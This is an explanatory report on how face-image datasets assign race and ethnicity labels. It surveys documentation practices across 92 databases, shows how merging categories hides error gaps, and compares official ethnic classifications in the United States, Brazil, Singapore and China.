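# Ethnicity Categories in Face-Image Datasets

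## What an ethnicity label on a face image records

A face-image dataset is a collection of face photographs that developers use to build and test face-analysis software. Many of these datasets label each photograph with a race or ethnicity, such as White, Black or East Asian. Each of these groups is an ethnicity category, and the full list of categories, with the rules for assigning faces to them, is the dataset's taxonomy. No taxonomy is universally accepted. Taxonomies differ in the number, names and boundaries of their categories, so a face labelled White in one dataset may be labelled Middle Eastern in another.

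The labels also differ in where they come from. The person in the photograph may have ticked "Black" on a form, a stranger may have picked it from a menu after looking at the picture for a few seconds, or a police officer may have typed it into a record years before the dataset was planned. Anyone who uses the labels to judge whether a system works equally well for everyone needs to know who assigned them and how.

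### Why datasets carry these labels

Software that analyses faces mostly does one of two jobs. Face recognition compares photographs to find the same individual, as a phone does when it unlocks for its owner. Face classification assigns a face to the gender, age band or ethnicity it appears to belong to. Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020), in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, studied the documentation of 92 image databases and found that those meant for recognition often had no ethnicity label on individual images. Matching a face to a person requires only a name or number identifying that person.

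Developers who do add the labels have three main uses for them. One is to balance the training data. A model trained mostly on White faces may do worse on other faces, so developers count the faces in each category and collect more where they are short. *Addressing Racial Bias in Facial Emotion Recognition* (2023), for example, estimated that 67.3% of the faces in AffectNet, a dataset of facial expressions, were European-American.

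Testers also need the labels to measure error gaps, the differences in a system's error rate between two groups, because they can't calculate a gap without first deciding who is in each group. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition software from many developers, reported in 2019 that rates of false positives, in which the software matches photographs of two different people, often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, describes the gaps in NIST's latest results as persistent.

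The remaining use is to train an ethnicity classifier, a model that learns from labelled faces to predict the category of a new one. Researchers use such models to fill in labels that a dataset lacks. Others use them for surveillance. Scheuerman and colleagues point to software used in China that was trained to pick out people who look Uyghur. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Act prohibits systems that sort individuals by race on the basis of their biometric data, but it does not prohibit labelling lawfully acquired datasets.

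### Five things a label may record

Nadia, an invented person, was born and raised in São Paulo and now lives in the United States. Her four grandparents all came from Lebanon. Her photograph could have a different label in each of five datasets.

| What the label records | Where it comes from | Nadia's label |
|---|---|---|
| Self-identification | Nadia, when someone asks how she describes herself | Latina |
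| Ancestry | Nadia's account of where her family came from | Lebanese |
| An observer's judgement | A stranger who sees only her photograph | Indian |
| An official record | A clerk who once filled in a form about her | White |
| Place of birth or nationality | Her passport | Brazilian |

The five datasets' labels disagree, even though each is an accurate record of something. The disagreement would matter in practice because *FairFace* (2019), a dataset whose labels come from people's judgements of photographs, has separate categories for Latino, Middle Eastern, Indian and White faces. Four of Nadia's five answers would therefore put her in four different groups.

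How people identify themselves depends on how they are asked. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) draw on the sociologist Wendy Roth to distinguish the identity a person gives in reply to an open question from the box the same person ticks on a form with fixed options. In *The multiple dimensions of race*, Roth (2016) argues that scholars use "race" for several correlated but distinct variables, and that the choice among them can change what a study finds about inequality. A fixed list may not include a person's answer. In the US health research programme All of Us, 92% of the participants who placed themselves in none of the official race categories identified as Hispanic or Latino, according to *Subcontinental Genetic Diversity in the All of Us Research Program* (Gouveia, Meeks and colleagues, 2025). A person's answer can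 also change over time. Hanna and colleagues cite research in which people's self-identification shifted with their arrest records and class position.

Ancestry concerns where a person's forebears lived, which depends on the date chosen. The US National Academies' report *Using Population Descriptors in Genetics and Genomics Research* (2023) gives the example of people of "European ancestry". Many of their genetic ancestors lived in central Asia and the Middle East only 8,000 years ago, and further back their ancestors lived in Africa. Researchers often set the date by asking where a person's parents or grandparents were born. Asking about Nadia's grandparents gives Lebanon, while asking about her parents could well give Brazil.

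Most face datasets with race labels use perceived labels, which an observer assigns from the image, rather than self-reported labels, which the photographed person states. The observer is usually an annotator, a person whom the dataset's creators pay or recruit to label pictures. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (Khan and Fu, 2021) cites studies in which observers' own identity affected how they classified others, and in which observers agreed less about faces that were neither White nor Black. According to *Capturing Complexity in the United States* (2012), most data collection treats self-identification and classification by others as interchangeable, even though self-identification reflects personal history, ancestry and upbringing, while other people go largely by appearance.

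The observer can be a machine. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), an audit of a very large set of captioned web images, began with pictures whose captions contained words associated with a race or ethnicity. It cropped out a million people for each of seven categories and had three AI models that read both images and text label every crop. A person counted as a clear example only if all three models agreed with the caption. This procedure is good at finding faces that fit a stereotype, and it discards faces on which the models disagree. The emotion-recognition study mentioned above shows how easily self-reported and inferred labels get mixed. One of its two datasets, CAFE, came with self-reported race, but the other, AffectNet, had no race labels, so the researchers used predictions from a FairFace-trained classifier. The study uses "race" for both sets of results, even though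 the AffectNet labels are what a model inferred from annotators' habits, not what people said about themselves.

The race in an official record may be based only on a stranger's glance. Police forces in the United States may take a person's race from the person, from another state record or from an officer's observation, and practice varies from place to place. Hanna and colleagues report that a person's recorded race can differ between records even within one jurisdiction. The photographs in MORPH, a face database, come from public records, and its creators found 33 people whose recorded race was inconsistent. According to Scheuerman and colleagues, the creators settled some of these cases by using the race recorded for at least half of a person's images. They settled others by looking at the photographs and agreeing among themselves, so those labels record the creators' own judgement.

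Place of birth is usually on file and rarely disputed. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) uses it as a stand-in for ethnicity because NIST has no finer information about the people in its photographs. To make the stand-in work, NIST picks countries with little recent migration between continents and leaves out others, such as France, the United Kingdom and the United States. This is a sensible precaution, but it limits whom the results describe. Brazil is not among the chosen countries, so Nadia would not appear in the test, and neither would someone born in London to Nigerian parents.

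The right label depends on the question. Hanna and colleagues match each one to the outcomes it suits, such as observed race for studying discrimination and self-classification for studying rates of disease. There is a good argument for using perceived labels for face software, since the software and the annotator both have only the picture to go on. But an error rate based on perceived labels covers only people whom annotators took to be Latino, a group that does not include Nadia, so it does not measure how often a system fails on Latino people as a whole.

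### Race, ethnicity and genetics

The column heading does not establish what the label means either. The National Academies define race as a system that societies and governments built to classify and rank people, based on beliefs about shared ancestry and inborn biological similarity. Their report defines ethnicity as a classification by claims of shared heritage, based mostly on perceived cultural similarities such as language, religion, food and dress. *FairFace* defines race by physical traits and ethnicity by culture. It treats Latino as a race, on the ground that observers can judge it from a face, while US government forms have long treated it as an ethnicity.

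Face datasets mostly do not distinguish race from ethnicity. Scheuerman and colleagues found that the documentation often used both words for a label based on skin tone and facial features. An "ethnicity" column seldom records anything about language or religion.

Genetics cannot supply the boundaries between ethnicity categories, because human variation does not come in separate blocks. Any two human genomes differ at only about one site in 1,000. The frequencies of genetic variants change gradually with distance, with slightly larger steps at oceans and mountain ranges that long impeded migration, and the National Academies stress that these steps do not correspond to racial groupings. Gouveia and colleagues compared the self-identified race and ethnicity of 230,016 unrelated Americans with about two million points in their genomes. They found gradients within each group rather than distinct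 clusters, and 93.4% of the genetic variance lay within the groups. In a plot from an earlier analysis of data from the same programme, participants had seemed to cluster by race. Gouveia and colleagues explain that the plotting method, UMAP, can exaggerate differences because it keeps close neighbours together at the expense of overall distances.

Appearance varies with geography, but there is no natural number of ethnic categories, so a face dataset's creators have to choose how many to use. The same is true of genetic variation. Software can often estimate where a person's recent ancestors lived by combining many tiny differences in their genome, but this does not show that humanity is divided into discrete races. Average genetic differences will appear between distant groups whether people are divided by geography into 2, 3 or 20 groups, so finding them is no evidence that the boundaries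 existed beforehand.

### How the list changes the result

An example with invented figures shows what the choice can do. Suppose that a tester runs a face recognition system on 1,000 faces labelled White and it makes errors on 2% of them, which is 20 errors. On 200 faces labelled Middle Eastern it makes errors on 8%, which is 16. The error gap is six percentage points, and the second group fares four times as badly as the first. Now suppose that the dataset's list has no Middle Eastern category and counts all of these faces as White. The merged error rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by the number of faces in each group:

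(1,000 × 2% + 200 × 8%) ÷ 1,200 = 36 ÷ 1,200 = 3%

The tester correctly reports 3% for White faces, but the report no longer shows the gap. With only 50 Middle Eastern faces, the merged rate would be about 2.3%, so merging hides the gap more when the group is smaller.

There are sometimes good reasons to merge categories. In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) examined software that generates images of faces. They condensed FairFace's seven categories to three (Black, white, and neither) to reduce ambiguity for the people judging the pictures. The last category combines Middle Eastern, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Latino and Indian faces, which hides any difference among those five groups.

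Error rates reported by ethnicity alone can hide large differences within a group. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (National Physical Laboratory, 2025) evaluated the software that British police used to search the Police National Database, using 401 volunteers who defined their own ethnicity. It counted a false positive when a search for a person with no photograph in the test database returned someone else's photograph with a similarity score above a set threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, this happened in 0.04% of searches for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. Among Black subjects, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. At a threshold of 0.9, there were no false positives for any group, but the software found the right person less often for Black subjects (87%) than for White (91%) or Asian subjects (98%). The Home Office says it has since bought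 an algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database.

Splitting categories leaves fewer faces in each group, which makes the error rates less reliable. If the invented dataset had only 25 Middle Eastern faces, an 8% error rate would mean two errors, and one more would raise it to 12%. NIST groups several countries into each of its regions partly to get larger samples. It reports East and South Asia separately because it considers people across Asia too varied in appearance for a single category. The National Physical Laboratory used only three ethnic groups because they are the largest in the national population and in arrest records. It therefore gave no separate error rate for the 24 of its 401 volunteers listed as "Mixed and Other".

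## How 92 face databases chose their categories

Few builders of face datasets explain how they chose the number and names of their categories. The main evidence comes from a survey of 92 databases by Scheuerman and colleagues. They ran their searches in December 2019, so the survey covers the databases that researchers were using in the second half of the 2010s, including one from 1993.

### What the survey counted

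Scheuerman and colleagues looked for databases mentioned in research papers, reasoning that researchers find such databases useful. They collected 16,505 manuscripts from the ACM and IEEE libraries of computing research. They kept the 781 that had face recognition or face classification as an author keyword, and then the 277 of those that appeared between 2014 and 2019. Those papers mentioned 160 databases. The team excluded video, audio and 3D collections, databases without people in them and two with no documentation, and merged most multiple versions of the same database, which left 92. A single mention was enough for inclusion, so obscure databases count as much as famous ones.

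For each database, the team recorded whether race (including skin colour) or gender appeared, and whether the creators labelled individual images or gave only summary figures such as "56% female". It also recorded whether the creators gave a source for their categories and whether they explained how they assigned the labels.

Of the 92 databases, 34 had no information about race or gender, 25 had only summary figures, and 33 had labels on individual images. All 33 had gender labels, and 15 also had race labels. For six of the 15, the documentation explained how the race labels were assigned, and for three of those six it also gave a source for the categories. For the other nine, the documentation doesn't show whether a label came from the person in the photograph, a paid annotator or the researchers. The same documentation often covered lighting, image quality and camera angles at length.

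Sourced lists of racial groups were even rarer than these figures suggest. The survey describes sources for 10K US Adult Faces, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark and IBM's Diversity in Faces, but only the first had a source for a list of named groups. The other two record skin type or facial measurements. Among the 25 databases with summary figures, only VGGFace2 had such a source. Its creators looked up celebrities' ethnicity in Freebase, an online collection of facts about people and things.

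The counts measure what creators wrote down, which may differ from what they did. For example, a laboratory could have asked everyone it photographed for their ethnicity and never mentioned it. Scheuerman and colleagues acknowledge that they sometimes had to infer what was not stated, and they suggest interviewing database creators.

### Where five of the lists came from

| Database | Categories | Where the labels came from |
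|---|---|---|
| 10K US Adult Faces | White, Black, Hispanic, East Asian, South Asian, Middle Eastern, other | Twelve online workers per face |
| MORPH (2008 release) | Black, White, Asian, Hispanic, Other | Police records |
| Radboud Faces Database | Caucasian, Moroccan | The university that photographed the models |
| PubFig | Asian, Black, Indian, White | Software trained on online workers' labels |
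| MS-Celeb-1M | Caucasian, Mongoloid, Negroid | No race labels on individual images |

Bainbridge, Isola and colleagues copied the race categories in the *10k US Adult Faces Database* from questionnaires. They built the database to study which faces people remember. *Establishing a Database for Studying Human Face Photograph Memory* (2012) describes how they generated about 25,000 names at random from US census data and downloaded roughly ten photographs for each from Google Images. The finished database has 10,168 photographs, but only 2,222 have attribute data such as race. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, supplied those labels.

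According to Scheuerman and colleagues, the seven categories used to describe strangers were ones that commonly appeared when Mechanical Turk workers described themselves in demographic surveys. The creators also compared their figures with the US census, whose categories don't match their seven. Scheuerman and colleagues could not work out how the creators had reconciled the two lists.

Other creators took their categories from the census itself. *Fairness is in the details* (2025), a paper on auditing face datasets, links the classification in many reference datasets to the US census of 2000. Census categories come with population figures, which a developer can use to check a dataset's balance. That is a good reason to use them for a dataset meant to represent the United States, but a poor one for photographs gathered from the web worldwide. Scheuerman and colleagues found no discussion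 in any of the databases with census categories of how governments had used those categories to decide who counted politically.

MORPH took its race categories from existing police records. Its creators were interested in ageing, and *MORPH Database* (Albert and Ricanek, 2008) discusses how changes in adult faces affect recognition software. Police photographs suited research on ageing because many people had been arrested repeatedly over several years. The 2008 release has 55,134 photographs of 13,617 people, and each photograph has one of five race codes. About 77% of the photographs are coded Black and only 154 are coded Asian, so the database is of little use for measuring error rates on Asian faces.

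Bingham, Yip and colleagues (2017) report in *MORPH-II*, a paper on errors in the database, that most of the information collected with mugshots is self-reported, according to the local police department. If that includes race, MORPH's labels are closer to self-identification than most. But the department was describing its data in general, and a person under arrest who must fit one of five codes has little freedom in how to answer.

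Bingham and colleagues settled the race labels of the 33 people in MORPH whose records were inconsistent on race, as part of a summer research programme nine years after the database's release. The survey by Scheuerman and colleagues mistakenly credits MORPH's creators with this work. It counts MORPH among the six databases with an explanation of their race labels, but the explanation it quotes came from Bingham and colleagues.

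Their method was partly circular, because the researchers prepared to judge the doubtful faces by studying MORPH photographs that they took to be correctly labelled. They therefore learned what each race was supposed to look like from the database they were correcting. A later account, *Preliminary Studies on a Large Face Database* (Yip, Bingham and colleagues, 2018), reports how many photographs each rule affected. The researchers relabelled 11 to match the majority of a person's records and 22 based on their own perception. They assigned another 33 to "Other", which had held only 63 photographs before, because they found the person's race too hard to tell. They also added a column to the cleaned file that marks every change and the reason for it, so anyone who disagrees can leave those photographs out.

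The categories in the Radboud Faces Database are the groups its models belong to. Radboud University, in the Netherlands, photographed 67 models making eight facial expressions. The models were Caucasian men, women and children, and Moroccan Dutch men. "Caucasian" and "Moroccan" describe them accurately enough, and the university does not present these labels as a way to classify people in general.

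The list causes trouble in comparisons between groups because it includes no Moroccan women or children. Comparing all the Caucasian faces with all the Moroccan ones therefore also compares a mixed group with a group of men. A tester who found more errors on the Moroccan faces would need to repeat the test with Caucasian men alone before attributing the difference to ethnicity. Radboud University puts the ethnicity label in the name of every image file. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* calls the label the "ethnicity of model" but does not explain who decided it.

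PubFig's four groups, "Asian", "Black", "Indian" and "White", seem to rest on common sense. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) wanted software to decide whether two photographs showed the same person by comparing traits that people can put into words. They chose 65 traits, including the four groups, "bald", "wearing hat" and "round face". Three Mechanical Turk workers labelled each example photograph, and the researchers kept a label only when all three agreed. The survey describes no source for the four groups.

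A list of this kind can work well for its original purpose of helping to match photographs, which only requires traits that are visible and fairly stable from one picture to the next. The four groups don't have to cover everyone or exclude one another, as they would in a taxonomy. The software answers yes or no for each group separately, so it could label the same face both "Black" and "White". Columbia University, which hosts the database, states that its researchers used their own classifiers, not human judgements, to compute the values supplied with PubFig's test images. When Kumar and colleagues tested those classifiers on photographs held back from training, accuracy ranged from 86% for "Indian" to 92% for "Asian". PubFig has 58,797 images of only 200 people, so a consistent mistake about one celebrity could affect hundreds of labels.

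Scheuerman and colleagues report that the documentation for MS-Celeb-1M, a Microsoft collection of celebrity photographs, listed "Caucasian", "Mongoloid" and "Negroid" as covering "all the major races in the world". These words belong to nineteenth-century race science, which sorted people into physical types and ranked them. The dataset's creators gave no figures for each group and wrote that its size guaranteed its diversity. A large dataset can still lack diversity, since a million photographs can all come from the film industries of a few countries.

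The survey found "Mongoloid" and "Negroid" in no other face database. "Caucasian", which comes from the same scheme, is still a common term and appears in Radboud and several other databases. Microsoft's dataset is no longer available from its website, and Scheuerman and colleagues think criticism from researchers and journalists was the likely cause.

### Whether to standardise

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a system makes more errors on people from India. PubFig has an "Indian" category. The workers who labelled 10K US Adult Faces would probably have labelled these people "South Asian", along with people from Pakistan and Bangladesh. In MORPH they could be among the few faces under "Asian" or "Other", and Radboud has no category for them. The tester can't combine results from the four datasets or check whether they agree. A shared list of categories would remove much of this difficulty.

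Scheuerman and colleagues begin by calling for more standardised methods of using and documenting race and gender, but they later conclude that a shared standard may be neither possible nor desirable. The two positions are compatible if researchers standardise how they document categories but not the categories themselves. Gender labels show how shared categories can be inadequate. Nearly all the databases with gender labels used two categories equivalent to male and female, which makes results easy to compare but leaves out non-binary people.

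A standard list of races would also be hard to apply across countries, because the distinctions that matter differ between them. A list based on the US census would omit Radboud's "Moroccan" category, but people of Moroccan descent are one of the largest minorities in the Netherlands, so a Dutch developer has good reason to test for errors on their faces. Developers also sell face software abroad, so a standard could spread one country's categories to places where few people recognise them.

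The survey instead recommends mostly that creators explain their choices. They should state which categories they included and left out, how they defined them, whether labels came from the people photographed or from their appearance, and what instructions the annotators followed. They should also describe the annotators' backgrounds and their own, because people's backgrounds shape what they see in a face. Scheuerman and colleagues don't want to make such disclosure compulsory, because it can put researchers from marginalised groups at risk. This documentation would show the tester why PubFig and MORPH can't be combined, and it takes little work compared with collecting the photographs.

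Some of the paper's other recommendations are harder to carry out. It encourages database creators to ask people how they identify, but acknowledges that the answers may be too varied for software to use. It also suggests licences that forbid particular uses of the race labels, and cites the Iranian Face Database, whose terms prohibit publishing its photographs of women. A licence can't stop someone who ignores it, but it does help creators keep track of who has the data.

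They also want researchers to revise or withdraw old databases. The people in the photographs would find it hard to ask for this themselves. In a 2023 follow-up listed on the University of Colorado Boulder's *Identity + Algorithms* page, Scheuerman and other colleagues argue that people have extreme difficulty tracing their own images when datasets are built from websites and public records. Someone listed under the wrong race in MORPH, for example, would first have to find out that the database includes them.

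### Documentation in 2025 and 2026

Some recent work is much more open about its categories. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* states that an "objectively valid set" of race categories is impossible. It lists the countries and search terms matched to each category, so a reader can see exactly what "South Asian" covered. It also warns that labels such as East Asian and Latino refer mainly to ancestry or ethnicity, which makes the visual cues less clear.

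*Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) takes its race labels from FairFace and states that they record what annotators observed. It lists what the labels leave out, including how people identify themselves and what race they think others see them as. Scheuerman and colleagues asked for this kind of explanation, although here it comes from a user of the dataset.

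*WIDER-FAIR* (2026) adds labels to 16,256 images from an older collection, WIDER-FACE. It defends labelling ethnicity instead of skin tone with two photographs of Barack Obama in which different lighting changes the apparent colour of his skin. The example is a fair argument against judging skin tone from uncontrolled photographs, but it does not help decide how many ethnic groups to use or where to draw the boundaries between them.

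These papers explain more than most of the databases in the survey did. But they are all about bias or fairness, which gave the researchers more reason than most to think about categories. Researchers built many of the survey's 92 databases for other purposes, such as matching faces or studying expressions. Only a count across a similar mix could show whether documentation has improved in general.

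## Why official lists differ between countries

Census categories appeal to dataset creators because a government has already defined them and counted the people in them. But governments write these lists to run particular policies, which differ between countries. The United States needed figures to enforce civil rights law, Singapore uses race to allocate public housing, and China's list determines which peoples the state recognises as minorities. A category that serves one of these purposes may mean little in another country or when applied to a photograph.

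Nadia, the invented woman from São Paulo with four Lebanese grandparents, fits each list differently.

| Official list | Groups | Nadia's label |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1997 standard | White, Black or African American, Asian, American Indian or Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander, with a separate question on Hispanic origin | White |
| United States, 2024 standard | The five groups of 1997, plus Hispanic or Latino and Middle Eastern or North African, all in one question | Middle Eastern or North African, Hispanic or Latino, or both |
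| Brazil | Branca (white), preta (black), parda (brown), amarela (yellow), indígena (Indigenous) | Probably branca |
| Singapore | Chinese, Malay, Indian, Others | Others |
| China | Han and 55 minority groups | None |

### The United States: categories for civil rights law

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House agency, sets the race and ethnicity categories for US federal data. It issued the first common list in 1977, largely because the government had new duties to enforce civil rights laws (OMB, 2024). For example, an agency checking whether an employer turns away Black applicants may compare the employer's records with local population figures, so both need the same categories. OMB warned in 1977 that the categories were not "scientific or anthropological in nature" (quoted in Starr and Pao, 2024, *The Multiracial Complication*).

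Politics influenced the revisions too. According to Starr and Pao, a movement of only a few thousand people campaigned in the 1990s for a multiracial category. Its leaders, mostly white women married to Black men, wanted their children to be able to claim both races. Civil rights groups feared that a separate category would shrink minority counts and weaken enforcement. Officials compromised by letting people mark more than one race but counting anyone who marked White and a minority race as a minority for legal purposes. OMB's *Revisions to the Standards for the Classification of Federal Data* (1997) also split the "Asian or Pacific Islander" category in two.

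The 1997 standard treated Hispanic origin as an ethnicity whose members could be of any race, so forms asked about it separately. Many Latinos found that none of the listed races fitted them and chose "Some Other Race" on the census. The 2024 revision replaces the two questions with one, "What is your race and/or ethnicity?" People may select as many of the seven categories as apply, and the form must not distinguish races from ethnicities.

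The Census Bureau had tested a combined question on 1.2 million homes in 2015. Starr and Pao report that the share of people choosing "Some Other Race", alone or with another answer, fell from 10.2% to 1.5%. The change in wording also moved many Hispanic respondents out of the White alone category. About half were counted as White alone under the two-question format, but only 19% were under the combined one, where about 70% chose only Hispanic.

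Some commenters objected that the plan would make Afro-Latinos disappear from the Black count, and in the 2015 test only 1.3% of Hispanic respondents identified as Black alone. OMB adopted the combined question anyway, since most comments on it were favourable, and listed how to count Afro-Latinos as a topic for more research. The same problem can affect tests of face software. If a system makes more errors on dark-skinned faces, a tester who counts Afro-Latino volunteers only as Latino removes some of those faces from the Black group and may understate the gap in error rates.

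The 2024 revision also takes people with origins in the Middle East or North Africa out of the White category. Some commenters also wanted an Italian or Mediterranean category, but OMB added only the Middle Eastern or North African one, which had many years of research and testing behind it. The group's size is still uncertain. Meguerditchian (2026), in *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?*, puts it at 3.1 to 5.2 million people in 2024, depending on how the estimate uses ancestry, race and language.

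Nadia could tick this category, since OMB's definition includes Lebanese people as an example. She could also tick Hispanic or Latino, which the 2024 definition extends to people of "Central or South American" culture or origin. In the past the Census Bureau has generally not counted Brazilians as Hispanic, even when they ticked the box. Because of a processing error in the bureau's 2020 American Community Survey, a large yearly questionnaire, the Pew Research Center was able to report in 2023 that at least 416,000 Brazilians in the United States, more than two-thirds of the total, had described themselves as Hispanic or Latino.

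Under its 2024 standard, OMB wants people to report their own race wherever possible. Where they can't, an observer may choose for them, and OMB encourages agencies to use only the seven broad categories when the observer is judging by sight. Agencies that publish survey statistics must also keep a record of how they obtained the data and make it available to users. In Scheuerman and colleagues' survey of face databases, nine of the 15 with individual race labels would fail that requirement.

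The 2024 standard is in force, but the country's largest surveys do not follow it. OMB (2025) moved the deadline for changing existing forms from March to September 2029, and OMB (2026) gave agencies until March 2027 to submit their plans. The Census Bureau had planned to use the new question in the 2027 American Community Survey. In May 2026 it announced it would keep the 1997 standard instead, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026).

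In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed not asking about race or ethnicity in the 2030 census. Its *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that the count exists to divide seats in Congress among the states and should be "colorblind". The census has covered race since 1790, Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) notes, and civil rights advocates warn that dropping it would endanger the data used to enforce voting rights. Nearly 150,000 comments had arrived when the consultation closed on 2 November, most of them against the proposal, according to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026).

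Under the proposal, the bureau could still ask about race in other surveys or take it from government records, according to Contreras (2026) in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*. The bureau has not explained how it would produce detailed counts without asking people. If it relied on records, some of the figures that developers use as a benchmark for self-identification would come from agency files instead of survey answers.

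Documentation that describes a dataset's taxonomy as "US census categories" therefore needs to give the year of the standard. A creator who follows the 1997 standard puts a Lebanese face under White, but one who follows the 2024 standard does not.

### How coding raised the multiracial count

The 2010 census counted 9 million Americans, or 2.9% of the population, as having two or more races. The 2020 census counted 33.8 million, or 10.2%. The American Community Survey had put the share at 3.4% as recently as 2019, and births and migration can't triple it in a year, although news reports described a multiracial boom.

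The census still used the 1997 categories in 2020, but the bureau changed how it collected and processed the answers. The Census Bureau's *Improvements to the 2020 Census Race and Hispanic Origin Question Designs* (2021) describes the new procedure:

1. The form gained a line under the White and Black boxes where people could write their origins, such as German or Jamaican.
2. The bureau read the first 200 characters of each written answer. In 2010 it had read only 30, so "Mexican American Indian and Portuguese and African American" had broken off at "Po".
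3. It gave each answer up to six codes, where the limit had been two.
4. It matched each code to a race, and added that race to the person's record if the person had not ticked it.

The bureau gives the example of someone who writes "Cuban", "Thai" and "Filipino". In 2010 it gave the two Asian origins priority over the Hispanic one and counted the person as Asian. In 2020 it coded all three. Cuban was not a race under the 1997 standard, so the bureau put it in Some Other Race and counted the person as two races, Asian and Some Other Race.

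The change could also make people multiracial when they had ticked only one race. If Nadia had ticked White and written "Lebanese, Brazilian", the bureau would have coded Lebanese as White and Brazilian as Some Other Race, and so counted her as multiracial. Starr and Pao describe the same result for people who ticked White and listed Argentina. The bureau coded White people who wrote "South African" as Black and White, because the rules treated African origins as Black. It coded someone who ticked White and wrote "English, German, Cherokee" as White and American Indian.

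Starr and Pao conclude that the multiracial boom was largely a statistical illusion. One of their reasons is that the multiracial count rose by almost 700% among people aged 65 or over, and by smaller percentages among younger groups. If more mixed-race births or a new willingness to claim several races had driven the rise, it should have been steepest among the young, as it was between 2000 and 2010.

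The numbers for Hispanic Americans also support them. The count of multiracial Hispanic people rose by 17.3 million, from 3.0 million to 20.3 million, which was about 70% of the 24.8 million increase in the total multiracial count. The coding rules affected Hispanic people most because no Latin American origin matched any of the named races.

To better estimate the effect of the new method, Starr and Pao compared the American Community Surveys of 2019 and 2021, the last before the change and the first full one after the disrupted survey of 2020. Between the two surveys, the number of Hispanic people recorded as White alone fell by about two-thirds, while the number recorded as White and Some Other Race rose roughly eightfold. Population change over two years can explain little of this shift. The comparison can't separate the effect of the new coding rules from that of the new write-in lines,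 since both were introduced together, and some people may have answered differently because the form now asked for their origins. Only the bureau could separate the two effects, by coding the 2020 answers under the 2010 rules, and it has not published such a count.

The bureau says its figures reflect both better methods and demographic change. *New York City's Burgeoning Multiracial Population*, an analysis of the city's figures, also attributes the increase partly to how the bureau collected and processed answers and partly to a "real and substantial demographic shift". This is compatible with Starr and Pao's view that the multiracial population has been growing slowly. They disagree with the bureau mainly over whether the new method is an improvement. The bureau thinks the origins people write in give a fuller picture of identity. Starr and Pao reply that people often list a distant ancestor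 who plays no part in how they see themselves, and that a national origin is not a race. Their argument is stronger for people who ticked one box, because those people could have ticked two.

This dispute affects any developer who balances a dataset against the census. A set of 10,000 faces meant to represent the United States would include 1,020 multiracial people if based on the 2020 census, but 340 if based on the 2019 survey. Many of the people counted in the larger figure would describe themselves as White, and annotators would probably label them White or Latino.

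### Brazil, Singapore and China

Brazil's statistics office, IBGE, asks people for their "colour or race". The first national census, held in 1872 while slavery was still legal, distinguished white, black and pardo people. The 1940 census added "yellow" after decades of immigration from Japan, and the 1991 census added Indigenous. In 1976, a national survey let people describe their colour in their own words, and they used more than 130 terms.

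In the 2022 census, 45.3% of Brazilians chose parda, 43.5% branca and 10.2% preta. Parda usually implies some mixture of African, European and Indigenous ancestry, but it is a single answer rather than several ticked boxes, so the parda population has no direct counterpart in the American count of people with two or more races. Because the question is mainly about colour, full siblings can truthfully give different answers. Nadia's Lebanese grandparents would affect her answer only through her appearance and how she sees herself.

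Brazil now uses its official categories in a policy of redress. Since 2012 a federal law has reserved places at federal universities for black, brown and Indigenous students, among others. Applicants declare their own colour, but many universities have panels that look at applicants to confirm the declaration. The panels generally judge appearance and disregard ancestry, reasoning that Brazilians discriminate by how a person looks. Their task is similar to a face annotator's, though they usually see the applicant in person or on video and know which list the applicant was choosing from.

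Singapore's four groups come from British colonial censuses. In the 2020 census, 74.3% of residents were Chinese, 13.5% Malay, 9.0% Indian and 3.2% Others. The government records a race for each citizen and uses it in daily administration. Since 1989, it has limited the share of each group in every public housing block to prevent ethnic enclaves. This policy works only if everyone has one category. Singapore has allowed double-barrelled races such as "Indian-Chinese" since 2011, but the housing rules use only the first part.

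These categories are broader than their names suggest. "Indian" includes people of Pakistani, Bangladeshi and Sri Lankan origin, and "Malay" includes people whose families came from Java and other Indonesian islands. "Others" includes Eurasians, Europeans, Arabs and Japanese people, so an error rate for that category would not describe any one of these groups. The list is still much better than the American one for testing software in Singapore, because the US standard puts Chinese, Malay and Indian people together under "Asian". A single error rate for that category would cover almost all of Singapore's population.

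China's list came from a state project to decide which ethnic groups to recognize. The new communist government promised minorities representation and a degree of autonomy. In the 1953 census it let people name their own group, and they gave more than 400 names. Teams of researchers and officials then sorted these into a much shorter list, relying on language, history and the groups' own leaders. The last group added, the Jino of Yunnan province in 1979, brought the total to 56, including the Han majority. Identity cards show a person's group, which has also affected university admission and, in the past, how many children a couple could have.

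China's official ethnic categories are as political as those of other countries. China counts the Indigenous peoples of Taiwan as one group, the Gaoshan, while Taiwan's government recognises 16. The Hui, one of China's largest minorities, mostly speak Chinese and differ from the Han chiefly in their Muslim heritage, so an annotator would have little basis for telling the two apart from faces alone. Nadia doesn't fit any category on the list, because it classifies China's own peoples. If she became a Chinese citizen, she would be recorded as a naturalised foreigner.

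### Face datasets that follow national and regional lists

Some researchers have built face datasets around distinctions that matter in one country. Radboud, for example, includes Moroccan Dutch men as a group. For *Are You from North or South India?*, Katti and Arun (2019) assembled 1,647 northern and southern Indian faces, all of which an international list would normally label Indian or South Asian. People in India sorted the faces correctly in somewhat under two-thirds of cases, compared with the half expected from guessing. Regional groups can therefore differ a little in average appearance, even though labels for individual faces are unreliable.

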